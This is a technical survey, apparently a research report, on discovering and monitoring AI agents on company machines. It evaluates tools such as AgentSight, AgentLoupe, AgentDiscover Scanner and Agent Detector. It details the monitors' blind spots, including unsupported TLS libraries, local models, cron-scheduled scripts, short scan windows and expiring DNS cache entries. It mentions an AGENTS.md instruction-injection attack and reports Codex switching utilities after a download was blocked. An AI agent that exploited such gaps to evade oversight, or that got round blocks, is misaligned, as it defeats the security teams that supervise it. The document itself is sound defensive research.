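Developers can add support for other libraries one at a time. The test list for *agent trace*, a monitor from the Linux project openEuler, has separate cases for Go and for the libraries rustls, GnuTLS and NSS. A security team searching for unknown agents therefore needs to know which libraries its monitor supports and which ones the company's programs use. Otherwise, a Go agent may make thousands of model calls without leaving any text in the capture.

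AgentSight can also miss the text sent to local models. If a model server on the same machine accepts plain HTTP, no encryption function runs, so AgentSight's encryption probes would not copy the text. A probe on the system calls that send data could copy it, because the text reaches the kernel unencrypted. If a program loads the model into its own process, there may be no network request for either kind of probe to record.

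### Following files after the agent has stopped: AgentLoupe

AgentSight's clues also fail when a file connects two events that are far apart in time. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it with cron, the Linux service that runs jobs at set times. When cron starts the script an hour later, the script's process does not descend from the agent's, and the model reply that led to it is far outside the 500-millisecond window.

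Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by attaching labels to processes, files and network connections. AgentLoupe reads model traffic with the same kind of uprobe as AgentSight, then works as follows:

1. When a process sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe recognises it by keywords and gives the process a numbered label.
2. Any child of that process inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label in a kernel table under the file's identity.
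4. When another process opens or runs the file, it receives the label, however much time has passed.

In the cron example, the script file carries the label of the prompt that produced it. When cron runs the script, the new process gets the same label, and so does the connection it opens. An analyst can follow the label from the connection back to the conversation.

Without limits, labels would soon spread to everything on a busy machine. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and records a pointer to the previous label. Users can also exclude chosen files from labelling or set labels to expire.

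Bao and colleagues tested the cron attack and a second attack that used an AGENTS.md instruction file. In the second attack, one session wrote an instruction into the file that made a later session run a command when it received an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. It recorded 165 raw log entries for the cron attack and 126 for the AGENTS.md attack.

They also measured overhead on three tasks similar to those in the AgentSight paper, running each five times. One version of AgentLoupe captured traffic but did not pass labels on, so the overhead of each function could be measured separately.

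| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead is again 2.9 percent, but it was highest for code writing in the original paper and for understanding a repository here. The negative figure for AgentLoupe is presumably due to chance, since recording events can't make a compiler faster. The individual figures are less reliable than the general result that capturing traffic and events adds a few percent of overhead and following labels can add several percent more.

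Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not trace either attack. AgentSight's published design supports this, but they did not run it on the attacks and list that comparison as future work. They also have not measured how often AgentLoupe labels the wrong process or misses a real link. For example, a backup program that opens every file would pick up labels from an agent's files even though it is unrelated to the agent.

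*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way without reading any model traffic. Its monitor marks a file after a tracked process writes to it, and marks another process only after that process successfully reads the file. In the paper's tests, the monitor slowed programs by 0.2 to 3.5 percent. It can show that a script came from an agent, but not which prompt led to the script.

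Both monitors could help trace agents that other agents create, though neither paper tests this. If Claude Code writes a home-made agent and cron starts it every night, the mark on the script would link it to Claude Code, and the inventory could list the two together.

### Secrets in the captured text

A monitor that copies prompts also copies whatever the agent has read. Many agents resend the earlier conversation with each request, so a single captured request can contain source code, customer records and command output from a whole session. Most of Claude Code's requests in the Chaser Systems tests were between 200 and 300 kilobytes. When AgentSight's developers captured Claude Code's traffic, they also recorded a login token, which could let someone else use the account.

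Passwords can enter the conversation too. Chaser Systems asked each coding agent to list the contents of a file with login details for Amazon's cloud. Codex, running in its automatic mode, read the file without asking for confirmation. An agent normally sends what it reads to the model, so a monitor would store a second copy of those login details.

AgentSight has some protection against this. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.15* (2026) lists a component for removing login headers, the part of a request that carries the token. The component does not remove passwords from the conversation itself. The project's documentation tells users to treat the recordings as sensitive. Version 1.0.29 saves them by default as database files in the current folder, so a developer who records a session inside a project could accidentally commit the prompts to its repository.

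Attackers already have reason to look for this kind of data. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which agents are active on a machine and which of their saved records are most likely to help an attacker. A central store with prompts from hundreds of employees would be a much better target than one developer's session files. It would also hold personal data, so the law on monitoring employees would apply.

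An inventory of agents doesn't need the full text. A monitor could check whether a request lists tools or contains the result of a command, save the process, time and model name, and delete the rest. AgentLoupe already recognises prompts inside the kernel from keywords near the start of a message, but it then stores the conversation. Until a discovery tool works this way, a team can limit the exposure by capturing text only for short periods, and only from unidentified programs that its connection records link to a model service.

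## Combining code and runtime evidence: AgentDiscover Scanner

AgentDiscover Scanner collects evidence from source code and from running machines, then compares the two. Source code shows what an agent program can do, but not whether anyone runs it. Events from a running machine show that a program calls a model service, but the security team can't tell from them whether it already has the program's code.

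DefendAI, a company that sells a platform for governing AI agents, publishes the scanner as open-source software. Users can upload their results to the platform, so the company benefits when a scan finds agents that nobody knew about. Nearly everything public about the scanner comes from DefendAI.

### Where the evidence comes from

DefendAI describes the scanner's sources of evidence as layers:

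| Layer | How the scanner collects it | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Parses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | Agent frameworks and calls to model services |
| Live connections | Lists open connections with psutil, a Python library | The process connected to a model service |
| Kubernetes | Reads Tetragon's eBPF events, or asks Kubernetes for its workloads | The pod or Deployment |
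| Installed software | Queries the machine with osquery, an open-source inventory tool | AI packages, desktop applications, editor extensions and browser history |
| Cloud and proxy logs | Fetches records from Amazon's cloud and two makers of web proxies | Model calls that the other layers cannot identify |

The code layer recognises LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It also looks for plain HTTP requests to model services. Like Trusera's scanner, it could therefore find the model call in the home-made script if someone committed the script with the service's address in the code.

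Tetragon records each connection as it opens, whereas psutil lists the connections that are open when the scanner checks. The psutil layer therefore misses any connection that opens and closes between two checks. The scanner monitors for 60 seconds by default, and one of DefendAI's examples monitors for only 10.

A scan that short can miss agents that connect only occasionally. Mohamed, a founder who introduced the scanner on a site for developers, describes a Python process in a production Kubernetes cluster that called OpenAI and Pinecone, a database for searching text by meaning, every four minutes. It had run for 11 days without the team's knowledge. If each call opened a connection only briefly, a 60-second scan would catch it about one time in four, and a 10-second scan about one time in 24. DefendAI's claim that the scanner finds such agents "in under 60 seconds" holds only if the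 agent has a connection open during the scan. The scanner also has a continuous mode, which suits discovery better.

Mohamed offers no evidence for the story and says there was no source code anywhere, but Python needs code to run, so the code must have existed at least on that machine. The process also may not have been an agent, since a scheduled job that adds new documents to a search database would make the same calls.

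When Tetragon is missing, the scanner uses Kubernetes' list of workloads, which does not include outgoing connections. The list can show that a container exists but gives little sign of what it does. ARMO, a company that sells Kubernetes security, gives the example of a manifest, the file that describes a workload, which declares Python 3.11, 2 GB of memory and one copy but does not mention an agent.

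### Confirmed, unknown and ghost agents

Let C be the set of agents that the scanner finds in code, and R the set that it observes running. DefendAI's three main labels are then:

- Confirmed = C ∩ R, the agents in both sets
- Unknown = C \ R, the agents in code that the scanner did not observe running
- Ghost = R \ C, the running agents with no matching code

Suppose a company scans its main repositories and watches its servers and Linux workstations for an hour one afternoon. It has approved all of the following agents except the home-made script:

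| Agent | In the scanned code | Seen running | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
| Report agent that runs at 2 a.m. | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Abandoned prototype | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Developer's home-made script | No | Yes | Ghost |
| Invoice agent whose code a contractor keeps | No | Yes | Ghost |
| Customer-service agent bought from a vendor | No | Yes | Ghost |

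The code scan alone finds three agents and the runtime scan alone finds four. Only the ticket agent appears in both, so together they find six. Both scans would miss a second home-made script that runs only at night, so six is a minimum.

The label "unknown" is confusing because the team has the code for these agents. It covers both the report agent, which runs every night, and the prototype, which nobody has started for a year. A longer scan would change the report agent's label to "confirmed".

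The three ghosts need different responses. The script is what the security team was hoping to find. If the contractor grants access to the invoice agent's repository, the team can use an option to add it to the scan. No matter how many of its own repositories the company scans, the bought agent will remain a ghost, because the company never had the agent's source code.

DefendAI defines a ghost as having "no corresponding source code, deployment record, or owner", but its rule for assigning the label checks only for matching code. The bought agent therefore gets the label even though it has a contract and somebody who manages it. DefendAI's sample output lists a ghost called `trading-bot` as a Kubernetes Deployment with no deployment record. But the Deployment is itself such a record, and its history may lead to the person who created it.

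The team can handle bought products with a list of known applications. If a program on the list calls a model service, the scanner labels it "shadow AI" instead of "ghost". The built-in list includes browsers, Office, Slack and Cursor, and a company can add its own names. But if a bought agent appears only as `python3`, adding that name could also stop the scanner from labelling home-made Python scripts as "ghost".

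The scanner can label Cursor "shadow AI" even in a company that pays for Cursor and encourages people to use it, because the label doesn't have its usual meaning of unapproved AI. A fifth label, "zombie", covers agents that have stopped running, which the scanner can recognise only if it detected them while they were active.

DefendAI also attaches a risk level to each label: critical for ghosts, high for confirmed agents, medium for unknown agents and shadow AI, and low for zombies. These levels depend mostly on which evidence the scanner found. An approved agent that answers questions about opening hours could be rated critical because a vendor wrote it, while an idle program with permission to delete customer records would be rated medium. The published output doesn't follow the scale consistently. One sample run has one confirmed agent, two unknown agents and four shadow AI findings.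 The last six should all be medium, but the run reports two medium risks and four low ones.

### Matching a process to its code

To label the ticket agent "confirmed", the scanner has to work out that a finding in a repository and a process on a server belong to the same program. They may have no name in common:

| Where the name appears | Example |
|---|---|
| Repository | `acme/support-tools` |
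| Agent in the code | `TriageAgent` |
| Container image | `registry.acme.example/tickets:4.2` |
| Kubernetes Deployment | `tickets` |
| Process | `python3 /app/run.py` |

According to DefendAI, the scanner combines findings from different layers into a "unified agent identity" and labels running agents with no match in the scanned code as ghosts. The documentation does not explain what counts as a match. The scanner's code is public, so a company should check the matching rule there before relying on the labels.

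A strict rule can miss real matches. The ticket agent would then appear twice, once as the unknown agent `TriageAgent` and once as the ghost `tickets`. The inventory would contain seven agents instead of six, none of them confirmed. The security team would investigate a program that its colleagues had written and approved.

A loose rule has the opposite effect. If the scanner required only that the code and the process use the same model service, one repository that calls OpenAI could confirm every process that does. The home-made script would then lose its ghost label, which is a worse error because nobody would investigate the script.

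DefendAI's description of proxy logs suggests that the rule may be loose, at least for them. A code finding that matches a proxy log entry becomes a confirmed agent, but the only useful contents DefendAI lists for an entry are the user, the destination and whether the proxy allowed the request. Of these, the destination is the most obvious one that the code could also contain. This is an inference from the documentation, and the scanner's code may apply further checks.

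The scanner's demonstration supplies a sample repository and starts three agents in Kubernetes, called `crewai-agent`, `langchain-agent` and `shadow-agent`. The expected result is two confirmed agents and one ghost. Because the confirmed agents are named after their frameworks, this result wouldn't show whether the scanner compares workload names, frameworks or something more reliable.

The same difficulty affects the list of outside services that the scanner attaches to each agent. In one example, the evidence that an agent uses GitHub is an extension installed in the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension suggests that someone on that machine uses GitHub, but it is weak evidence that the agent does. DefendAI gives the link medium confidence and reserves "confirmed" for connections that the scanner observed.

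### What image labels and build records could add

Container images can carry labels that make the match much easier. A widely used standard defines `org.opencontainers.image.source` for the address of the source code and `org.opencontainers.image.revision` for the version, which is usually a Git commit. With these labels, a scanner could trace the ticket agent as follows:

1. Tetragon's record of the connection identifies the process and its container image.
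2. The image's labels give the repository and commit.
3. The scanner analyses the code at that commit and finds `TriageAgent`.
4. The process's command contains `/app/run.py`, so the scanner checks whether that file starts `TriageAgent` or another agent in the same repository.

This would also solve a problem with scanning the latest code, which may give an agent different tools from the version that is running.

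However, labels can easily be wrong. Anyone who builds an image can type any address in its label. An image also inherits labels from its base image unless the developer replaces them, so the ticket agent's label could point to the project that maintains the base image.

A signed build record is stronger evidence. The build system records which commit it used and the digest of the image it produced. A digest is a long number calculated from the image's contents, and any change to the contents gives a different one. If the running image's digest matches the one in the record, a team that trusts the build system can be confident about which code went into the image.

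A build record signed by the vendor could identify the bought agent and its publisher, even though the source code stays private. The scanner could then treat the agent as a known product rather than a ghost.

The home-made script has no image or build record, but Tetragon records the folder in which a program started. If that folder is a copy of a Git repository, its Git settings usually contain the repository's address. If the developer keeps the script in an ordinary folder, nothing links it to a repository and "ghost" is the right label. DefendAI's documentation doesn't mention image labels or build records.

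### Why a mail program appeared to call Google's AI service

DefendAI publishes four detections that it describes as real scan output:

| Program | Service reported | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Google AI | 993 |
| Microsoft Edge | OpenAI | 443 |
| Cursor | Anthropic | 443 |
| OneDrive | OpenAI | 443 |

The first line is the false match mentioned earlier. Port 993 is for email, and Mail was probably reading a Gmail account. The error matters more here because Mail would enter the inventory as an agent.

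A monitor has to find a service's name separately from its address, as Coroot, which makes an eBPF monitoring tool, explains for its own product. The mistake could have happened in three steps:

1. The scanner looked up `generativelanguage.googleapis.com`, the name of Google's AI service, and saved the addresses it received.
2. Mail connected to Gmail at one of those addresses, because Google uses the same address for several services.
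3. The scanner recognised the address and printed the AI service's name beside the port that Mail was using.

This explanation is an inference, because DefendAI does not describe how the scanner assigns names, but it would account for an AI service's name appearing with an email port. Coroot mentions reverse DNS, which looks up the name registered to an address, as the most obvious method. Reverse DNS is a less likely cause here, because looking up a Google address normally returns a generic name that doesn't identify a service.

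If Mail is on the list of known applications, the scanner would label it "shadow AI". Otherwise, the scanner would label it a "ghost", which has the highest risk level.

The OneDrive detection may have the same cause, but the port doesn't settle the question because OneDrive and OpenAI both use 443. Edge is a browser, so its connection could come from a person using a website. Canale and Soulis deliberately excluded browsers when linking connections to agents. Only the Cursor detection involves a program known to contain an agent. Four lines are too few to estimate the scanner's precision, but it is surprising that DefendAI chose these as its example and kept them through several releases.

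Version 2.8.0 can read proxy logs, which contain the name of the service and so avoid errors from shared addresses. But according to DefendAI, the scanner reports a log entry with no match in the code as a ghost, with the employee's account name in place of a process name. The documentation describes no exception for browsers in these logs, so someone who opened a chat website could appear in the inventory as a critical ghost agent under their own name.

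### One application or fifteen components

Even a scanner that made no mistakes could report very different totals, depending on what it counts. DefendAI gives the example of one LangGraph application in which a supervisor assigns tasks to three workers. It divides the application into 15 components:

| Component | Number |
|---|---|
| Workers | 3 |
| Supervisor | 1 |
| Links to a model, one for each worker and the supervisor | 4 |
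| Workflow graph, tool runner, document search, memory, prompt templates, output parser and human approval step | 7 |

A prompt template has no loop and cannot act, so it is not an agent by the definition used here. Each worker is an agent if it chooses its own actions and has tools to carry them out. The supervisor is a borderline case, because its only action may be to choose a worker. The program could reasonably be counted as one application, three agents or four agents, but 15 is the number of its parts. A company with 20 such programs could report anywhere from 20 to 300 "agents".

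DefendAI writes that the number of components is "routinely" 5 to 15 times the number of agents a team believes it has, but it provides no data for this. In its example, the ratio of 15 comes entirely from splitting a program the team already knew about into components, so the ratio doesn't show how many agents the team had missed.

Listing components is still useful. AgentFlow's bill of materials lists them to show which tools an agent can reach, and a team may want to know that someone has replaced one worker's model. The inventory could give the application one entry, list its agents and other components underneath, and report the totals separately. DefendAI says its scanner lists each component separately, but the expected output in the demonstration is three results for three agents, possibly because the demonstration is older than the section on components.

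DefendAI also claims that the scanner can detect ghosts among the components. If one worker's model link starts calling a different service, that link becomes a ghost while the application stays confirmed. This would be hard to detect from the connection layers alone, because when the workers run inside one Python process, a connection record identifies the process but not the worker. The scanner could detect that the process had reached a service absent from its code, but it would need more evidence to identify the worker responsible.

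DefendAI writes that only runtime observation can catch a change to a prompt template stored in a configuration file. This claim is harder to support, because DefendAI also says that the scanner's connection layer captures no packets, and a list of connections contains no prompts. Rereading the configuration file would reveal the change, as would a monitor such as AgentSight that copies requests before encryption.

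Copies can also inflate the total. An agent that runs on a laptop, in a test cluster and in production could be counted once or three times. DefendAI's paid platform is meant to recognise the copies as one agent, but this too depends on an undocumented matching rule.

### What an accuracy test would need

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the scanner, and DefendAI gives no figures for precision or recall. The demonstration is useful for checking that an installation works, but DefendAI chose all three agents and designed them to produce a known result.

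A proper test would start with machines on which the testers know every agent. The agents should include home-made scripts, commercial products, agents that run only at night and agents whose code is outside the scanned repositories. Testers could draw examples from each of Canale and Soulis's classes of agents on employees' computers, which include command-line tools, desktop applications and code editor extensions. The test would also need ordinary programs that could cause false alarms, such as a mail program connected to Gmail and a summariser that calls a model but has no tools.

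The testers would have to record which code each process came from. They could then measure how well the scanner matches code to processes separately from how well it detects each, since it can find both and still fail to connect them. Running each layer alone and then all of them together would show how much combining them adds.

The result must also include the length of the scan and the scanner's version. A measurement of one version may not hold for the next, and new versions come out often. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists 28 versions between 6 February and 8 April and another three on 29 May.

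Before starting, the testers would need to decide what counts as a correct ghost. Suppose the scanner in the six-agent example finds all three ghosts and also reports Mail as a fourth. By DefendAI's rule, a ghost is a running agent without code in the scanned repositories, so three of the four reports are correct and the precision is 75 percent. If the company wants to find agents that nobody approved, only the home-made script counts, and the precision of the same scan is 25 percent.

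## Telling agents from programs that behave the same: the Agent Detector experiment

Canale and Soulis tested their own scanner, Agent Detector, on a machine where they knew every agent. The machine also had ordinary programs that could cause false alarms. Agent Detector is an open-source program for Windows laptops. Once an hour, it takes a snapshot of running programs, open connections, settings and installed software. It tells the user what it found but doesn't block anything.

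The Agent Detector experiment tested ways to tell agents from ordinary software, which can also open connections and run shell commands. It compared rules that use only this behaviour with a rule that also checks which service the program connects to. Agent Detector doesn't use eBPF, but the same problem affects any monitor of running programs.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify an agent

Replacing the model service in the developer's home-made script with the public index of Python packages creates a behavioural twin, a program that behaves exactly like an agent but talks to a service that is not a model. The twin requests information from the index every few seconds and runs a fixed command after each reply. It starts the same processes and opens the same connections at the same moments as the original script.

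Canale and Soulis describe everything a monitor can observe about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is behaviour, which includes the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of connections. Identity, ι, is text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher's signature, a server's name or a provider's address range. The name `python.exe` counts as behaviour because it shows what kind of program is running but not which product.

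Let a be an agent and b its behavioural twin, so that β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For any detector f that uses only behaviour:

f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

The detector receives identical input for both programs, so it must give the same answer for both. If it reports an agent, it raises a false alarm about b, and if it doesn't, it fails to detect a. More training data would not change this.

The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It matters in practice only if real machines run many programs that closely resemble agents, as developers' laptops probably do. Installing a package with npm, the JavaScript package manager, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run an install script in a shell. An administrator's script may call a Microsoft service and run commands. A rule that checks only for a connection and a shell will flag both, though neither behaves exactly like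 an agent.

Whether two programs are twins also depends on what the monitor records, and a more detailed record leaves fewer twins. Tetragon's process and connection events could be the same for the home-made script and its twin, apart from the remote address. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built to capture the messages as well, would record a conversation with a model for one and package queries for the other.

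### Could timing tell them apart?

The argument applies to exact twins, and real automation may differ from real agents in ways that a better detector could measure. A model's reply often arrives in small pieces, which gives the connection's traffic a particular timing pattern. An agent also tends to start a command soon after a reply ends. Canale and Soulis leave testing a detector that uses these features to future work.

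Studies of encrypted traffic make the idea plausible. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier on the sizes, directions and timing of packets. It identified which of ten models had written a reply with 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged over the models. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that timing and volume are enough to distinguish agent behaviours.

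However, all the traffic that Pouryousef and colleagues used came from models or agents, and the classifier only chose among known labels. It was never tested on distinguishing an agent from other software, such as a package installer. All the agent teams also used the same small model, running on the researchers' own server. The results show that model traffic has recognisable patterns, but they don't show that other software lacks those patterns.

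Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested a similar idea on agents that use a web browser. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. They expected the agent to pause while the model worked and then perform a burst of actions, so they designed four measurements to capture this pattern. Their classifier found every agent, even after they removed all four measurements.

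The classifier relied instead on a side effect of Playwright, a browser-control tool that can click a button without the stream of movements a physical mouse produces. An ordinary Playwright script would probably leave the same sign, making it a twin. The experiment couldn't test this, because Choudhary and colleagues generated their bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real bots. A timing-based detector for laptops could have the same weakness, so testing it would require real automation built with the same tools as the agents.

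Real coding agents can also behave like people. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week of alerts from the security company's Windows product in June 2026. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows utility, then switched to another utility when Sophos blocked the download. A fixed script would not normally adapt like this, but a human attacker or a determined developer would. Sophos could study these alerts as agent activity because it had traced them to known products, which is evidence of identity.

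### A rule that combines behaviour and identity

Agent Detector reports a probable agent when two things are true at the time of the scan:

1. A process that isn't a browser is talking to a known model service.
2. A shell or an interpreter, such as Python, is among its children or grandchildren.

A model server on the same machine can take the place of the known service. Agent Detector also has separate rules for MCP servers, automated browsers and settings that point to an unfamiliar model service. It recognises 39 products by name and other traces.

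Agent Detector has a catalogue of model services with 184 entries, but the Windows connection table lists only IP addresses, without hostnames. To identify the service behind an address, Agent Detector checks whether the address falls within a provider's published range, such as Anthropic's, or looks for it in the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily keeps the answers to recent lookups.

A match with Anthropic's own address range gives medium confidence, which is enough for an alert. A match through the DNS cache to a shared address gives only low confidence, so Agent Detector raises an alert only if the process also has a shell.

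The shell requirement doesn't prevent every error caused by shared addresses, because the cache holds lookups by every program on the machine. If an approved application looks up a model service and npm then contacts a package server at the same address, Agent Detector could report npm as a probable agent, because npm also runs a shell. No ordinary program in the experiment caused this error, but few of them used the same delivery networks as the model services.

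The rule also differs from the definition of an agent. It misses an agent that edits files or calls web services from within its own process, because that agent starts no shell. It can also flag a program that is not an agent, such as a nightly job that asks a model to summarise the day's code changes and then runs Git. This job would meet both conditions, although the model chooses none of the commands.

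The nightly job shows that checking the service does not completely solve the problem of twins. If an agent and a fixed job behave the same way and use the same model service, then x(a) = x(b), and a detector that uses only behaviour and identity has to treat them alike. A security team would have to read their code or messages to tell them apart.

### How the experiment worked

Canale and Soulis ran the experiment on one Windows 11 laptop, the first author's own development machine. Each test started one or more programs, waited eight seconds, observed them for 24 seconds and stopped them. The main set had 24 tests:

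| Group | Tests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agents | 12 | Scripts that contact a model service and run a shell, with variants that use a local model, an MCP server, an automated browser or brief connections |
| AI components | 3 | A program that loads a model library, an MCP server on its own, and a program that calls a model but has no tools |
| Benign workloads | 9 | Three behavioural twins, five developer tasks such as installing packages, and a loop that runs Git |

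The twins were copies of the agent scripts that used a different service: the Python package index, the npm package index or Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud data. The Git loop had inherited a setting that contained the address of a model service, but it didn't connect to that service.

Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key. After the service refused the request, the script sent a harmless command to its shell anyway. This cost nothing and reproduced the outward signs of an agent, but no model chose the commands. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector finds programs that contact a model service and act on the machine. It can't show whether the detector would distinguish an agent from the nightly job, because no benign workload both called a model and ran a shell.

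Canale and Soulis compared four detectors:

- Name matching looks for the program names of known agents.
- The interpreter rule flags an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that has a connection on port 443 and a shell among its children or grandchildren.
- The any-process rule drops the requirement for an interpreter.
- Agent Detector uses its full set of rules.

Each test ran five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, and a program counted as detected if the detector found it in most of the five runs. The three simpler detectors checked the machine about once a second, while Agent Detector scanned three times per test.

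An early trial went wrong because a coding agent was running the experiment. Agent Detector correctly attributed a test MCP server to that agent, which had indirectly started it. Canale and Soulis then started each test through a short-lived launcher, so that the test programs had no ancestor process still running.

### What each detector found

The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Precision and recall cover the agents and benign workloads, and leave out the AI components.

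| Detector | Agents found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Any-process rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |
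| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) | 0.92 (0.62–1.00) |

The three simpler detectors had the same scores at both privilege levels. Name matching found none of the synthetic agents because they had no product names. It did find the real AI tools on the same laptop, so this result shows only that it can't find home-made agents.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as the argument implies, and also flagged the npm installation. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no connection on port 443, and the agent that controlled a browser, which had no shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose program name was not on its list of interpreters.

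The any-process rule made similar mistakes with the laptop's everyday software. It flagged Claude Code, but also the editor Visual Studio Code and Windows Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop. Visual Studio Code and Explorer both have encrypted connections and can start shells.

The precision of these rules depends heavily on how many twins the experiment includes. Of the interpreter rule's 13 reports, 9 were correct (69 percent). Without the three twins, 9 of 10 would have been correct, and with ten twins, 9 of 20 (45 percent). These figures do not estimate the rule's precision on a company's laptops.

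The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment is too small to rank the detectors. Agent Detector's true recall could be as low as 0.74, and the any-process rule's could be as high as 0.98. By the same method, no false alarms in nine tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 34 percent. Even these limits assume that the tests are a random sample of real programs, but Canale and Soulis chose the tests.

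The result for the twins is more reliable. In every run as a standard user, the behavioural rules flagged every twin and Agent Detector flagged none. The only relevant difference between a twin and its agent was the service, which only Agent Detector checked.

### Why the scores flatter Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis write that Agent Detector's scores are the most inflated in their paper. Running as a standard user, it found the OpenAI agent and the intermittent agent in only three of five runs each, but the majority rule counts both results as complete successes.

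The researchers also changed the program after seeing its mistakes. Version 0.3.0 flagged the Git loop because of the setting the loop had inherited. Version 0.3.1 missed all four agents whose providers use shared addresses, so its recall was at most 8 of 12 (0.67), lower than that of both behavioural rules.

Canale and Soulis first thought the four misses came from a lack of administrator rights. When runs with administrator rights failed the same way, they traced the misses to an error in how Agent Detector searched the DNS cache. They corrected it in version 0.3.2 and repeated the same tests. The published scores show that the corrections worked, but the five affected tests no longer show how the program would handle cases its developers haven't seen.

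The scoring is also generous. Agent Detector gets credit for any finding of at least medium confidence, even one that shows only that a program calls a model. It got credit for the browser agent and the intermittent agent this way. If only reports of a probable agent counted, it would have found 10 of the 12 agents, a recall of 0.83.

Agent Detector also reported all three AI components. Canale and Soulis left these out of the calculation because a company may want to know about them. With the components left out, Agent Detector gets a perfect score on both measures. If they counted as false alarms, 12 of its 15 reports would be correct and its precision would be 0.80.

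Finally, every test scanned for the agent seconds after the agent started, when its DNS answer was usually still in the cache. An hourly scan would rarely run that soon after an agent starts, so Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments to measure the effect of timing.

### How often a scan finds an intermittent agent

One of the 12 synthetic agents called Anthropic every ten seconds. It closed the connection five seconds after each call and started one brief shell per call. Canale and Soulis ran it for about seven minutes and scanned the laptop 40 times at random intervals.

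The agent had an open connection during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15, or 38 percent of all scans (confidence interval 23 to 54 percent). Only four scans found the connection and a shell at once. Agent Detector requires both when a provider uses a shared address, so if the agent had used such a provider, about one scan in ten would have found it.

This also explains the lower recall as an administrator. In the main experiment, the agent's calls and the scans both followed a regular schedule, so each run checked almost the same point in the agent's cycle. Agent Detector found the agent only when the third scan began within about 26 seconds of the start. This timing, not the extra privileges, caused it to miss the agent in all five administrator runs. Because the five runs checked almost the same point, they were also much less informative than five independent tests.

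Real agents may keep a connection open more of the time. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten agent frameworks on coding tasks and found that they spent about 47 to 78 percent of each run waiting for the model. The connection has to stay open during that wait, so a scan during a run would often find it.

Shells are harder to catch because they often run only briefly, and some tool calls may not use one. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that tools took 13 to 24 percent of total task time and that shell commands typically lasted four to six seconds. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took at most 28.7 percent of the time in Claude Code. That maximum came from a set of tasks with many web searches and page downloads, which may not need a shell. In two of the frameworks Hong studied, more than half of the tool calls ran none of the common shell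 commands.

In these studies, agents ran one task after another. On a real laptop, an agent also waits while its user reads, types or takes a break, so a check at a random moment in the working day is less likely to detect it.

### How quickly DNS evidence expires

Windows removes each DNS answer from its cache when the answer's lifetime ends, but the program's connection can stay open much longer. After the answer is removed, Agent Detector still has the address but can't match it to a service.

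Canale and Soulis tested this with OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the aggregator OpenRouter, all of which use shared addresses. For each service, a synthetic agent kept one connection open for six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. They ran the test three times, for a total of 12 connections and 288 scans.

All 12 connections lasted until the end, but Agent Detector identified none of them after 295 seconds. It could identify Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for two to five minutes. OpenAI's DNS answers last at most 60 seconds, and Agent Detector identified OpenAI for 55 seconds in one run, for ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. It identified the service in 168 of the 288 scans.

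Closing the connection after each call made the service easier to identify, because the agent then had to look up the name again. In a test with this pattern, 25 of the 31 scans that found an open connection also identified the service. A permanent connection is therefore easy to detect if it goes to Anthropic's own address range, but hard if it goes to a shared address.

Agent Detector also has difficulty with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, because each customer has a different server name. On the Windows version that Canale and Soulis tested, the function for listing the whole DNS cache returned nothing, so Agent Detector could only look up exact names it already knew and could not use DNS to recognise these customer-specific ones.

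### What an hourly scan would catch

In normal use, Agent Detector scans two minutes after a user logs in and then every hour. If an agent starts at a random time and is detectable for d minutes, the chance that an hourly scan catches it is d/60, up to a maximum of one. The measurements above give these rough chances:

| Agent | When a scan can catch it | Chance for one hourly scan |
|---|---|---|
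| Keeps a connection to Anthropic open | While it runs | Nearly 100% |
| Calls Anthropic intermittently, as in the experiment | While a connection is open | 38% |
| Opens one connection to Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq | At most 5 minutes after the DNS answer | At most 8% |
| Opens one connection to OpenAI | At most 1 minute after the DNS answer | At most 2% |
| Runs once for five seconds | While it runs | 0.1% |

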